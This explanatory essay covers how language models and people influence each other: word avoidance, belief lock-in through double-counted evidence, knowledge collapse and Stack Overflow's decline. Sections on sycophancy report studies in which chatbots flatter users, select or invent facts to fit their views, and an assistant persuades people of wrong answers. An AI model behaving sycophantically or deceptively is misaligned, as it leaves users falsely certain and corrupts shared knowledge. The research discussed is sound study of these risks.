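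The fall of "delve" below its expected level seems to suggest that people are avoiding it, since a word that models merely stopped overusing should return to normal. But GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do, so exposure to it might also push the word below normal. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common in podcasts. Mezeklieva notes that in scientific abstracts, words that researchers had publicly identified as typical of ChatGPT declined after early 2024, while the less discussed "significant" kept rising. Han proposes testing avoidance more fully by comparing words that models overuse equally, to see whether the ones people recognise as machine-like fall more.

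Written text adds a complication, because an author can let a model write an abstract and then delete "delve" from it. The abstract would look more human even though the author wrote no more of it.

Mezeklieva's study, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, tested whether people can keep changing their style to stay ahead of a model that learns from them. It used 21 chains of five people. Each chain started with a news article of about 200 words written by GPT-5.2, and each participant edited the article to make it look more human before it went to the next person. To show what the model could now do, participants also saw two articles that GPT-5.2 had edited to imitate the previous person's changes. A chain would have ended early if two people in a row had felt their edits made no improvement.

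None of the chains ended early. Only five of the 105 participants thought they had failed, but three of those were in the last generation, so the task may have been getting harder. Participants often chose simpler words, shortened sentences and removed examples, and some added spelling mistakes.

The articles' vocabulary also became less varied. Mezeklieva measured this with a score based on how long a text continues before its words become too repetitive. The score fell by about 10 points per generation, from starting values between roughly 115 and 290. Sentence structure showed no consistent change, and a small rise in errors was not statistically significant. Earlier studies cited in the thesis found that language models use a less diverse vocabulary than people do, so participants' attempts to write less like a model may have made their vocabulary more like a model's.

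The experiment has important limits. Participants judged their own success, so we don't know whether readers would have found the articles more human. GPT-5.2 imitated people's edits because a prompt told it to, which is much quicker and more direct than learning them through retraining. All 21 chains had the same instructions, so the loss of variety might come from repeated editing of any kind. A comparison group that edited the same articles for clarity would help settle this.

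The calculation for human writing that follows the model can also cover people who steer away from it, in which case γ is negative. When half of the training text comes directly from the model, a γ of −0.2 raises the true fresh share from 50% to 60%, so each round leaves 40% of the error instead of 50%. In this simple calculation, mild avoidance corrects an overused word faster than indifference does.

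This assumes that people who avoid the model's style move back towards how they would otherwise have written, but the Amsterdam articles suggest that they may write more plainly instead. People also can't avoid what they don't recognise as coming from a model. A writer may delete "delve" because it sounds like a chatbot, but nothing about the date 1821 shows that it came from one.

### Following one item around the loop

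These studies show that AI systems can change people's judgements and word choices, and that a large share of the pages available for training contain model text. The claim that this influence reaches later models is mostly an inference. Experiments on model collapse show that training on model output changes a model, but not how much the text people wrote under a model's influence has changed any model now in use. Han therefore draws the return to training as only a possible path. The next section covers Qiu and colleagues' search for traces of the loop in ChatGPT conversations.

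None of the studies described here follows one item from a model's output into human use and back into a model through its training data. The research on "delve" comes closest, because it has measured the word in several generations of models, in papers and in speech. People used the word more after ChatGPT's release, but later GPT models used it less, so this case doesn't show the loop reinforcing itself. Yakura and colleagues believe OpenAI reacted to the word's reputation. If so, the developer's decision outweighed whatever the models learned from the additional human use.

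A rare factual error would be easier to trace than a common word. Researchers could look for a false claim that appears in a model's answers but not in any earlier web archive, then search later archives for pages that repeat it. They could ask the people who wrote those pages where they found the claim. Finally, they would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with those pages and one without, and ask both the same question. Without this comparison, they couldn't rule out that a later model made the same mistake independently, just as two models might both date the footbridge to 1821 because they learned from the same old pages.

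## Can the loop make people certain of something false?

Suppose a neighbour tells the lock-keeper that the footbridge dates from 1821. If the neighbour got the date from a plaque they have both read, the lock-keeper would be double counting if she treated his opinion as a second piece of evidence. In the human–model loop, people can double count their own opinions when the model repeats what it learned from them. In theory, this can make a whole population almost certain of something false.

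### Twelve jurors and one trial

Navarro and colleagues illustrate double counting with a simulated jury of 12 people. The jurors have all heard the same evidence, and each gives the plaintiff's case a probability of 60%. They take a straw poll by passing around a notepad. Each juror writes down a vote, tears off the sheet and passes the pad on, leaving an imprint that the next juror can read. The vote reveals nothing new about the case, but the next juror treats it as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time.

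The prior and the reliability are the same as in the story of the mill and the canal, so the posterior probability of the plaintiff's case is again 93% after a vote for the plaintiff and 14% after a vote for the defendant. Each juror votes by sampling from the posterior, so the next juror switches sides 6.9% of the time after a vote for the plaintiff and 14.3% of the time after a vote for the defendant. In the long run, the plaintiff gets 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.069) of the votes, or 67%. The paper's text gives a reliability of 0.95, but its printed calculation uses 0.9. With 0.95, the long-run share would be 68%.

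The villagers, by contrast, settled at 60%. They interpreted what they heard correctly, because a detail really did have a 90% chance of fitting the teller's belief. The jurors use the wrong likelihood, because they assume their neighbours know something about the case that they themselves don't.

The exaggeration is limited here. As the jurors' trust in each other's votes approaches 100%, the long-run odds approach the square of each juror's starting odds. If the starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, the limit is 1.5² = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. In effect, the jury counts the trial at most twice, because each juror passes on only a vote and not how sure they are. If people also pass on their certainty, and it comes back to them, it can keep growing.

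### When certainty comes back

Qiu and colleagues model this with one language model and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity, such as the length of the bridge. In each round, they each take a new, noisy measurement. Each person's private estimate is the average of their own measurements so far.

People also form an overall estimate by combining their private one with the model's. They multiply the certainty the model claims by a trust weight λ₂ and treat the result as extra evidence. If λ₂ is 1, they count the claimed certainty in full, and if it is 0.5, they count half of it. The model does the same with every person's overall estimate, using a weight λ₁.

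It helps to count certainty in measurements. Let *h* be the number of measurements that would justify the certainty a person claims, and *m* the same number for the model. After round *t* + 1,

h_{t+1} = (t + 1) + λ₂ m_t

m_{t+1} = (t + 1) + (N − 1) λ₁ h_t

The first term in each line counts the measurements that the person or the model has actually made. The second is the certainty each takes from the other's claims. When *N* − 1 people each claim a certainty of *h*, they add (*N* − 1)λ₁*h* to the model's certainty, and one round later the model adds (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂*h* to each of theirs. Each round therefore multiplies the claimed certainty by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, so it shrinks if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per round.

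The table shows the results of these equations for 100 people and one model, with λ₁ equal to λ₂. This calculation is not from the paper.

| Trust in each direction | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Certainty one person claims after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 13 measurements | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 33 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,019 | about 1 million |
| *Measurements the whole group has made* | | *1,010* | *2,020* |

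With a trust of 0.2, each person claims more certainty after ten rounds than all the group's measurements together could justify. After 20 rounds, a new measurement counts for about a millionth of a person's estimate. This is called lock-in, where contrary evidence keeps arriving but no longer has any noticeable effect.

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that the probability of convergence is zero if the product is above 1. The theorem must mean the overall estimate, because that is the estimate whose error the proof analyses. As printed, it refers to the private estimate, but this is the average of someone's own measurements, so it converges to the truth whomever they trust. Simulations with 15 runs per setting fit this reading. When the product was 0.9, the group's estimates approached the truth. At 1.0 they did so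 with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

By passing on their full beliefs, the villagers who inspected the bridge in turn let evidence accumulate along the chain. This worked because nobody in a one-way chain hears their own belief again. In a loop people do, so the same habit leads to counting the same evidence twice. People could avoid this by telling the model only what they had measured, not what they had concluded with its help.

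### How false would the belief be?

Even when the probability of reaching the truth is zero, the error can be small. In the example with a trust of 0.2, the first two rounds of measurements get 75% of the weight in the final estimate. But 100 people made those measurements, and most of their errors cancel out. The permanent error is typically less than a tenth as large as the error in a single measurement, so the group becomes far too certain of a length that is only slightly wrong.

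The error is much more serious if everyone's early evidence is wrong in the same direction. Averaging doesn't help when most sources have copied the same incorrect plaque. If a scan of the builder's bill then appeared in the twentieth round, it would come too late to change anyone's mind.

The threshold also depends on how the weight a model gives each user changes with the number of users. For 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in, and for a million people, slightly above 0.001 is enough. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. If the model gave all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the threshold would reduce to λ₂ = 1. Lock-in would then require people to treat the model's claims as more certain than the model presents them. The risk of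 lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether training treats a million similar opinions as a million pieces of evidence or as one. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate λ₁ for a real language model.

A loop can lead a group to the wrong answer even without runaway certainty. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study a population in which each person makes one observation, then repeatedly averages the opinions around them with the output of an AI system trained on the population's opinions. The weights always add up to one, and everyone eventually agrees, but the loop changes how much each person's observation counts. If members of a majority mostly listen to each other, their views already get too much weight, and an AI that closely follows current opinion repeats those views to everyone.

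Acemoglu and colleagues call a way of weighting the training data robust if it improves learning across a range of plausible societies. They find a range of robust weightings when the AI updates slowly enough, but none when it updates too quickly. Separate systems trained on particular communities or topics improved learning in every setting the researchers considered. These results suggest slower retraining and more specialised models as possible remedies.

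### Do people notice the echo?

The lock-in model assumes that people treat the AI as an independent source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect, which means mistaking agreement between overlapping sources for independent confirmation. There is some evidence that professionals do this. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists ignored the overlap between their own information and an AI's prediction. But the radiologists also gave the prediction too little weight, which partly offsets the first mistake.

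Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how the two mistakes combine. Suppose a worker and an AI have equally good evidence and share all of it. An ideal worker would give each opinion half its usual weight so that the shared evidence counts once, but a worker who ignores the overlap counts it twice. A better AI can make this worker less accurate, because it supplies more evidence to double count. If the worker fully trusts the AI, this can happen once the two share more than half of the AI's evidence. The threshold is higher for a worker who trusts the AI less.

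Kong and colleagues applied this model to data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI's information only 0.285 times the ideal weight. At that weight, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before a better AI could do harm. The overlap in these data was too small to show whether the workers noticed it.

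Low trust alone may not prevent lock-in. If we use 0.285 as a rough value for λ₂, the echo still grows when (*N* − 1)λ₁ is above 3.5. A model with many users would pass that threshold if it gave their claims the same combined weight as those of four people it took at face value.

### Do people stop trusting a model that is wrong?

The lock-in theorem also covers trust that varies between people and changes over time, as long as it changes slowly and total trust stays above the threshold. Lock-in could therefore fail if people lost enough trust in a model that misled them.

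In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the right answer in the first four discussions. For others, it argued for the wrong answer every time. People who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and four wrong answers in a row had not made the unhelpful assistant less persuasive.

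Feedback did not fully protect people either. The first experiment used GPT-4.5 and ended with a discussion of a question that the participant had been unsure of. The assistant persuaded 95% of the people it had helped, but also 61% of those it had misled four times. Jones and colleagues had instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, so an assistant that makes honest mistakes might persuade fewer people.

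The people in Qiu and colleagues' model get some feedback because they keep measuring the bridge. In real life, someone whose measurements kept contradicting the language model would presumably start to trust the measurements instead. But if the group's error is as small as in the example with a trust of 0.2, one person would need more than 100 measurements to notice it. Most people get no feedback at all about the date of the bridge.

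### One hundred simulated people

To test whether something similar happens with opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people. Another copy of the model played an authority, which saw the group's opinions and gave the group a summary of them. The simulated people then updated their views. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring.

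A language model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's opinions lost most of their variety and clustered at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Ginsburg, the average opinion began near the middle and finished around 0.9.

The instructions probably explain part of this. They stated that the authority had expertise and that the simulated people trusted it, for example to a "moderately high" degree. They also limited each opinion to fewer than ten words, ruled out calling the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance, so a simulated person had no way to stay undecided. The simulation introduced no new evidence, so it could not test whether the final opinions would have resisted it. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should add such evidence.

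### Signs of the loop in ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues' third source of evidence is WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They removed conversations that seemed to come from automated programs. They used language models to list the concepts in the rest, such as "climate change", and arranged these concepts in a tree, with related ones on neighbouring branches. Users' messages counted as more diverse if two concepts picked at random from them tended to be farther apart in the tree. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

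If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after the website switches to a new version of GPT trained on more recent human data.

| Comparison, for concepts related to values | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Conversations with GPT-4 over time | Fell (p < 0.05) |
| Conversations with GPT-3.5 over time | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Trend at each of three version switches | Turned downwards (p < 0.05) |
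| Individual heavy users after a switch | Fell (p = 0.07) |

The evidence is mixed. The rise among GPT-3.5 users contradicts the prediction, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been finding more varied uses for the model. The p-value of 0.07 for individual users means that a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if new versions had no effect. The estimate for individual users was also negative with five other ways of measuring diversity or selecting the data, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

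The downward turns at the version switches are the most striking result, but they don't show that the loop caused them. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it learned from. Users might change what they ask because the model gets better at some tasks or starts answering in a different style. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they propose randomised experiments, such as using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some users. WildChat also records only which subjects people raise, not what they believe or whether it is true.

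### A chatbot that agrees with everyone

In the lock-in model, one AI pools everybody's opinions and gives everyone the same answer. A chatbot can also echo a single user through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that sycophancy can mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

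Their user has seen some data *d*₀, samples a hypothesis *h*\* from the posterior and mentions it to the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example *d*₁ that fits *h*\*. The user thinks the example comes from the world and updates in the usual way. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might mention and the examples they might get, the new belief in any hypothesis *h* is

Σ_{d₁} p(h | d₀, d₁) Σ_{h\*} p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀) = Σ_{d₁} p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

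The sum over *h*\* is the probability the user gave that example beforehand. It is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The average belief is therefore the same as before the conversation, and the chatbot has not moved users as a group any closer to the truth.

Individual users, however, become more certain. Suppose 1,000 people each give the mill a probability of 60% and the canal 40%. About 600 of them mention the mill to the chatbot and 400 mention the canal, and 90% of the details each person gets back fit what they said. One fitting detail makes a person who said "mill" 93% sure, and two make them 99% sure. Eventually, about 600 people are certain of the mill and 400 of the canal, whichever is right. If these people write about the bridge, the next model's training text will mention the mill as often as before, but with much less doubt.

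Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people first think of a narrower rule, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and said how sure they were, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. The model's instructions differed between groups.

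| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples worked far better than either, because they often broke the narrower rule. Confirming and contradicting examples, however, did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. In another group, whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery itself may matter less than the choice of examples. The puzzle was abstract and took about five minutes, and people may react differently to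 questions they already care about.

### Spirals in ideal reasoners

Some people have become convinced of extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots, for example that they had made a great mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this happens only when the user reasons badly.

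In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states an opinion sampled from their current belief. The chatbot then sees two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing a fact if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

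Users almost never became certain of something false when the chatbot was impartial. When every reply was sycophantic, they did so in half of the conversations, because the outcome depended only on which opinion the user happened to state first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. This lowered the rate but did not remove the problem, because a chatbot can still choose which true facts to mention. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, so at least one supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If a user firmly believes the claim and the chatbot always picks the most agreeable fact, the user hears support for it in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. The user's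 confidence tends to rise even though everything the chatbot says is true.

The second remedy was to warn users. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot works and estimates how sycophantic this one is from its replies. False certainty was much less common among informed users, but still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Beyond that it declined, because extreme sycophancy is easy to spot. With both remedies together, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Informed users did worse with chatbots that selected true facts than with ones that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

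Bayes' rule limits how large this remaining risk can be. If an informed user's assumptions are correct, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. So a warning would help an ideal reasoner a great deal. But even a small risk matters when there are so many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

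Real users don't reason ideally, and their chatbots do more than select facts. Two of the people whose cases Chandra and colleagues cite came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes chatbots that dismissed evidence against a delusion and used affectionate language, neither of which appears in the simulation.

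Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy directly instead of relying on factual accuracy or warnings. That may take several fixes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as a model moving further towards the user's belief than the evidence justifies, which resembles a λ₁ that is too high within a single conversation. It cautions that fixing this may not stop a model from overpraising people's work or endorsing their moral views.

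### Sycophantic advice that brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. If sycophancy worked as these models suggest, they should have moved further apart. The 1,500 participants faced decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Compared with people who had no chat, participants with opposite leanings who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result beforehand, 82% expected them to move apart.

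A chatbot told to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, so the useful information still gets through. They think users don't discount enough, though, when a chatbot flatters more than usual. The informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulation behave similarly. Another user study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), also found a smaller effect than the theory suggests. People became slightly more confident after discussing a topic with a chatbot, but the increase did not differ significantly between sycophantic and objective versions. These discussions averaged about three exchanges, compared with 100 rounds in the simulated spirals.

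Conlon and Schwardmann's result is reassuring about individual spirals but less informative about lock-in. A chatbot that gives everyone similar information should bring their opinions closer together, which is also how a whole population converges in the lock-in model. In the tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the movement was towards the truth. But each participant discussed a decision only once, and no chatbot learned from their choices. The experiment therefore could not show whether the gain in accuracy would last once later models were trained on the opinions of people advised by earlier ones.

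## Does reliance on models reduce what people find out and publish?

In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, everyone takes a new measurement in every round, however certain they are. Real people may stop measuring once a language model gives them a good enough answer. This can lead to knowledge collapse, in which the knowledge people hold and use narrows because models mainly supply the common part of it. Unlike the sampling loss in repeated training, knowledge collapse can happen even if models lose no knowledge.

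If the schoolteacher's model had learned from the lock-keeper's page and correctly dated the footbridge to 1811, the schoolteacher would still have had no reason to look at the builder's bill, which might also show who paid for the bridge. If nobody looks at the bill, nobody will publish that information, and later models can't learn it.

### Cheap answers from the middle

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people learning from a bell-shaped curve that represents all knowledge, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for a sample from an AI, or buy nothing. The AI samples only from the middle, by default within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which excludes roughly two fifths of the curve. Public knowledge consists of the 100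 most recent samples.

People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the true curve. This gives them a reason to look for rare knowledge, which becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. But they have to estimate its value from earlier rounds.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 if the AI's samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they cost 20% less and 0.40 if they cost half as much.

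The gap keeps widening only if generations replace each other. Every ten rounds, newcomers arrive who assume that current public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know. Without them, public knowledge loses part of its tails and then stops changing. The effect also depends on how much the AI leaves out. If it omits only what lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 5% of the curve, the damage is minimal.

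Peterson tested whether models favour the middle of the curve by asking two small ones, Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian came up 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. These two old models strongly preferred obvious answers, but the test doesn't show how far from the middle a current model's answers would extend, and the simulation's result depends heavily on that.

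Easy copying can also fail to help a community when the copied information is out of date. In Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution, copying saves effort only while enough other people are learning for themselves. As copiers multiply, more of what they copy is out of date, until they do no better than the people who learn for themselves. Le reports that Collins and colleagues (2026) found the same paradox in a simulated population that could also learn from an AI. The paradox disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed then learned for themselves. This remedy works only if people can see that an answer has failed, and a wrong date in a walking guide may never cause a visible failure.

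### Knowledge as a by-product

In Peterson's model, AI does harm because its answers are narrow. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an AI that gives accurate advice about each person's situation, and the harm comes from the work people no longer do.

The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People need both to make a good decision. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. But the doctor is rewarded only for treating the patient, so the contribution to general knowledge is a by-product.

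Write *X* for how precisely the community knows the general facts and *e* for each person's effort. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

e^(α − 1) = k · G(X) · g(s + λe + τ)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and *k* is a constant. *G*(*X*) is the chance of getting the general part of a decision right. *g* is the benefit of slightly better information about one's own case, and it shrinks as that information improves. The information consists of what the person already knew (*s*), what their effort reveals (*λe*) and the AI's advice, whose accuracy is *τ*. Effort therefore becomes more worthwhile as general knowledge increases, while more accurate advice reduces the benefit of making it.

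The stock of general knowledge in the next period, *X′*, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + ce) + Σ²

Here *ce* is what everyone's effort adds to the stock, and *Σ²* is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, *ε* = 1/(*α* − 1), which is the percentage change in effort when its reward changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When *X* is small, the effort needed to keep the stock constant is proportional to *X*², by the second equation. People's actual effort is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2), because *G*(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X* when *X* is small. If an already small stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to a hundredth, so a small enough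 stock grows back. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to a millionth, and the stock continues to shrink.

Above an elasticity of 4, the community therefore has a tipping point. If its stock of general knowledge starts below that point, the stock shrinks to nothing, even without AI. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy the stock collapses wherever it started. Below an elasticity of 4 there is no tipping point, but more accurate advice still leaves the community with less general knowledge. In both cases, people's overall welfare eventually falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

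Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could respond by suppressing the advice until knowledge recovers and then capping how accurate the advice can be. The cap would be hard to set safely, because the best accuracy can be close to the critical level at which knowledge collapses. For very large communities that have a tipping point, they prove that the best accuracy is 1/*α* times the critical one. If the elasticity is above 4, *α* is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the critical level. Their other remedy, better ways to pool what people learn, raises welfare in every version of the basic model and carries no such risk.

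The threshold of 4 depends on the particular functions in the model. In one extension, a person's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to *e*^β instead of *e*, and the threshold becomes 4/β.

### What makes a model tip

In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy never changes, so nothing that people write affects later models. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, include this missing link. They track people's cognitive ability *H*, the quality of the available data *Q* and the capability of models *M*. Leaving out terms for outside help, such as education, and combining some constants, their equations are

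dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH

dQ/dt = cH − puM

dM/dt = qQ − ruM

where *u*, between 0 and 1, is how much of their thinking people hand over to AI. Ability grows with practice and declines with reliance. Able people improve the data, model-written text makes it worse, and models improve or decline with the data they learn from.

For any fixed *u* above zero, Wu and colleagues' equations are linear and have a single resting point, to which the system always returns as long as none of the three quantities reaches zero. This conflicts with their report of a critical level of reliance at which the system switches from growth to degeneration. With every constant set to 1, the resting points are as follows.

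| Reliance on AI (u) | Ability (H) | Data quality (Q) | Model capability (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

More reliance makes every outcome worse, but none reaches a tipping point. Wu and colleagues placed their threshold where the slope of the data quality curve changed most, and even a smooth curve can have such a point.

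A small change to the first equation, not made in the paper, produces a real tipping point. Suppose people rely on AI more as their ability falls, so that *u* = 1/(1 + *H*^k). With *a* and *b* set to 1, ability then changes at the rate (*H*^k − *H*)/(1 + *H*^k). If *k* is 2, ability below 1 shrinks towards zero and ability above 1 keeps growing. If *k* is ½, ability returns to 1 from either side. As with the elasticity of effort, the outcome depends on how sharply people react, here by relying more on AI as their ability falls.

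Wu and colleagues built their model without measurements, choosing three sets of constants to illustrate growth, balance and decline. They describe it as a conceptual framework that has not been validated quantitatively, but they offer predictions that researchers could test, including that people who rely more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary.

### Objections to the economic model

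Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity of effort either. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between occupations. Licences, legal liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine gives good answers. Someone who learns only to solve an immediate problem has less reason to keep learning. A single elasticity for a whole society could therefore hide a few fields that are close to collapse.

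They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist, and an assistant can help a programmer turn a one-off repair into public documentation. This is a good objection to the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues cover both possibilities in extensions. If AI makes discoveries of its own, knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers the level at which it settles. If AI also helps people pool what they know, the decline continues only when that help grows slowly enough. The dispute is therefore about the size of these contributions, which are likely to be large in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and small in local history.

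Kallel and El Louadi also say the model predicts that AI's advice will get worse as shared knowledge declines. But in the basic equations, the advice stays accurate while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. If the advice did get worse, people would have more reason to make an effort themselves, which would slow the decline in shared knowledge.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that each generation consists of identical people who make a single choice and never overlap with the next generation. Robbins argues that including the older generation, whose importance evolutionary anthropologists recognised thirty years ago, would change the results about stability. In Peterson's simulation, too, knowledge narrows progressively only when newcomers replace their predecessors, so both theories may exaggerate the danger where older people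 keep teaching.

The proposed cap on accuracy also has a practical problem, because no developer gains by making its own product worse. Kallel and El Louadi think better pooling of human knowledge is far more promising.

### The fall in public questions

The clearest evidence of people publishing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The site's public database shows that the number of questions fell to 1,442 in July, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

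| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The July 2026 figure was 99.3% below the monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the totals depend on when someone counts them. For December 2024, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions and PPC Land gives 17,938, probably because users and moderators deleted many questions between the two counts. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

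AI can't be the only cause. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the site's moderators went on strike in 2023 and that its rules on AI content changed. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), described by Kallel and El Louadi, provides better evidence of AI's effect. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. A general loss of interest in asking questions online would not explain that difference.

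The pattern differs on other sites. *Good Question!* (2026) reports no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties. Acemoglu and colleagues report that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while automated visits more than offset the fall. Photographers on the image site Unsplash uploaded less, and left more often, after their pictures appeared in an AI training set. They may have objected to that use of their work, which is a different reason from no longer needing other people's help.

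Knowledge doesn't necessarily decline when people post fewer questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) notes that total activity doesn't show which kinds of knowledge are disappearing. Stack Overflow already holds about 24 million questions, so little is lost when someone doesn't post a question that repeats an old one. But if nobody asks about a fault in new software, the solution may go unrecorded.

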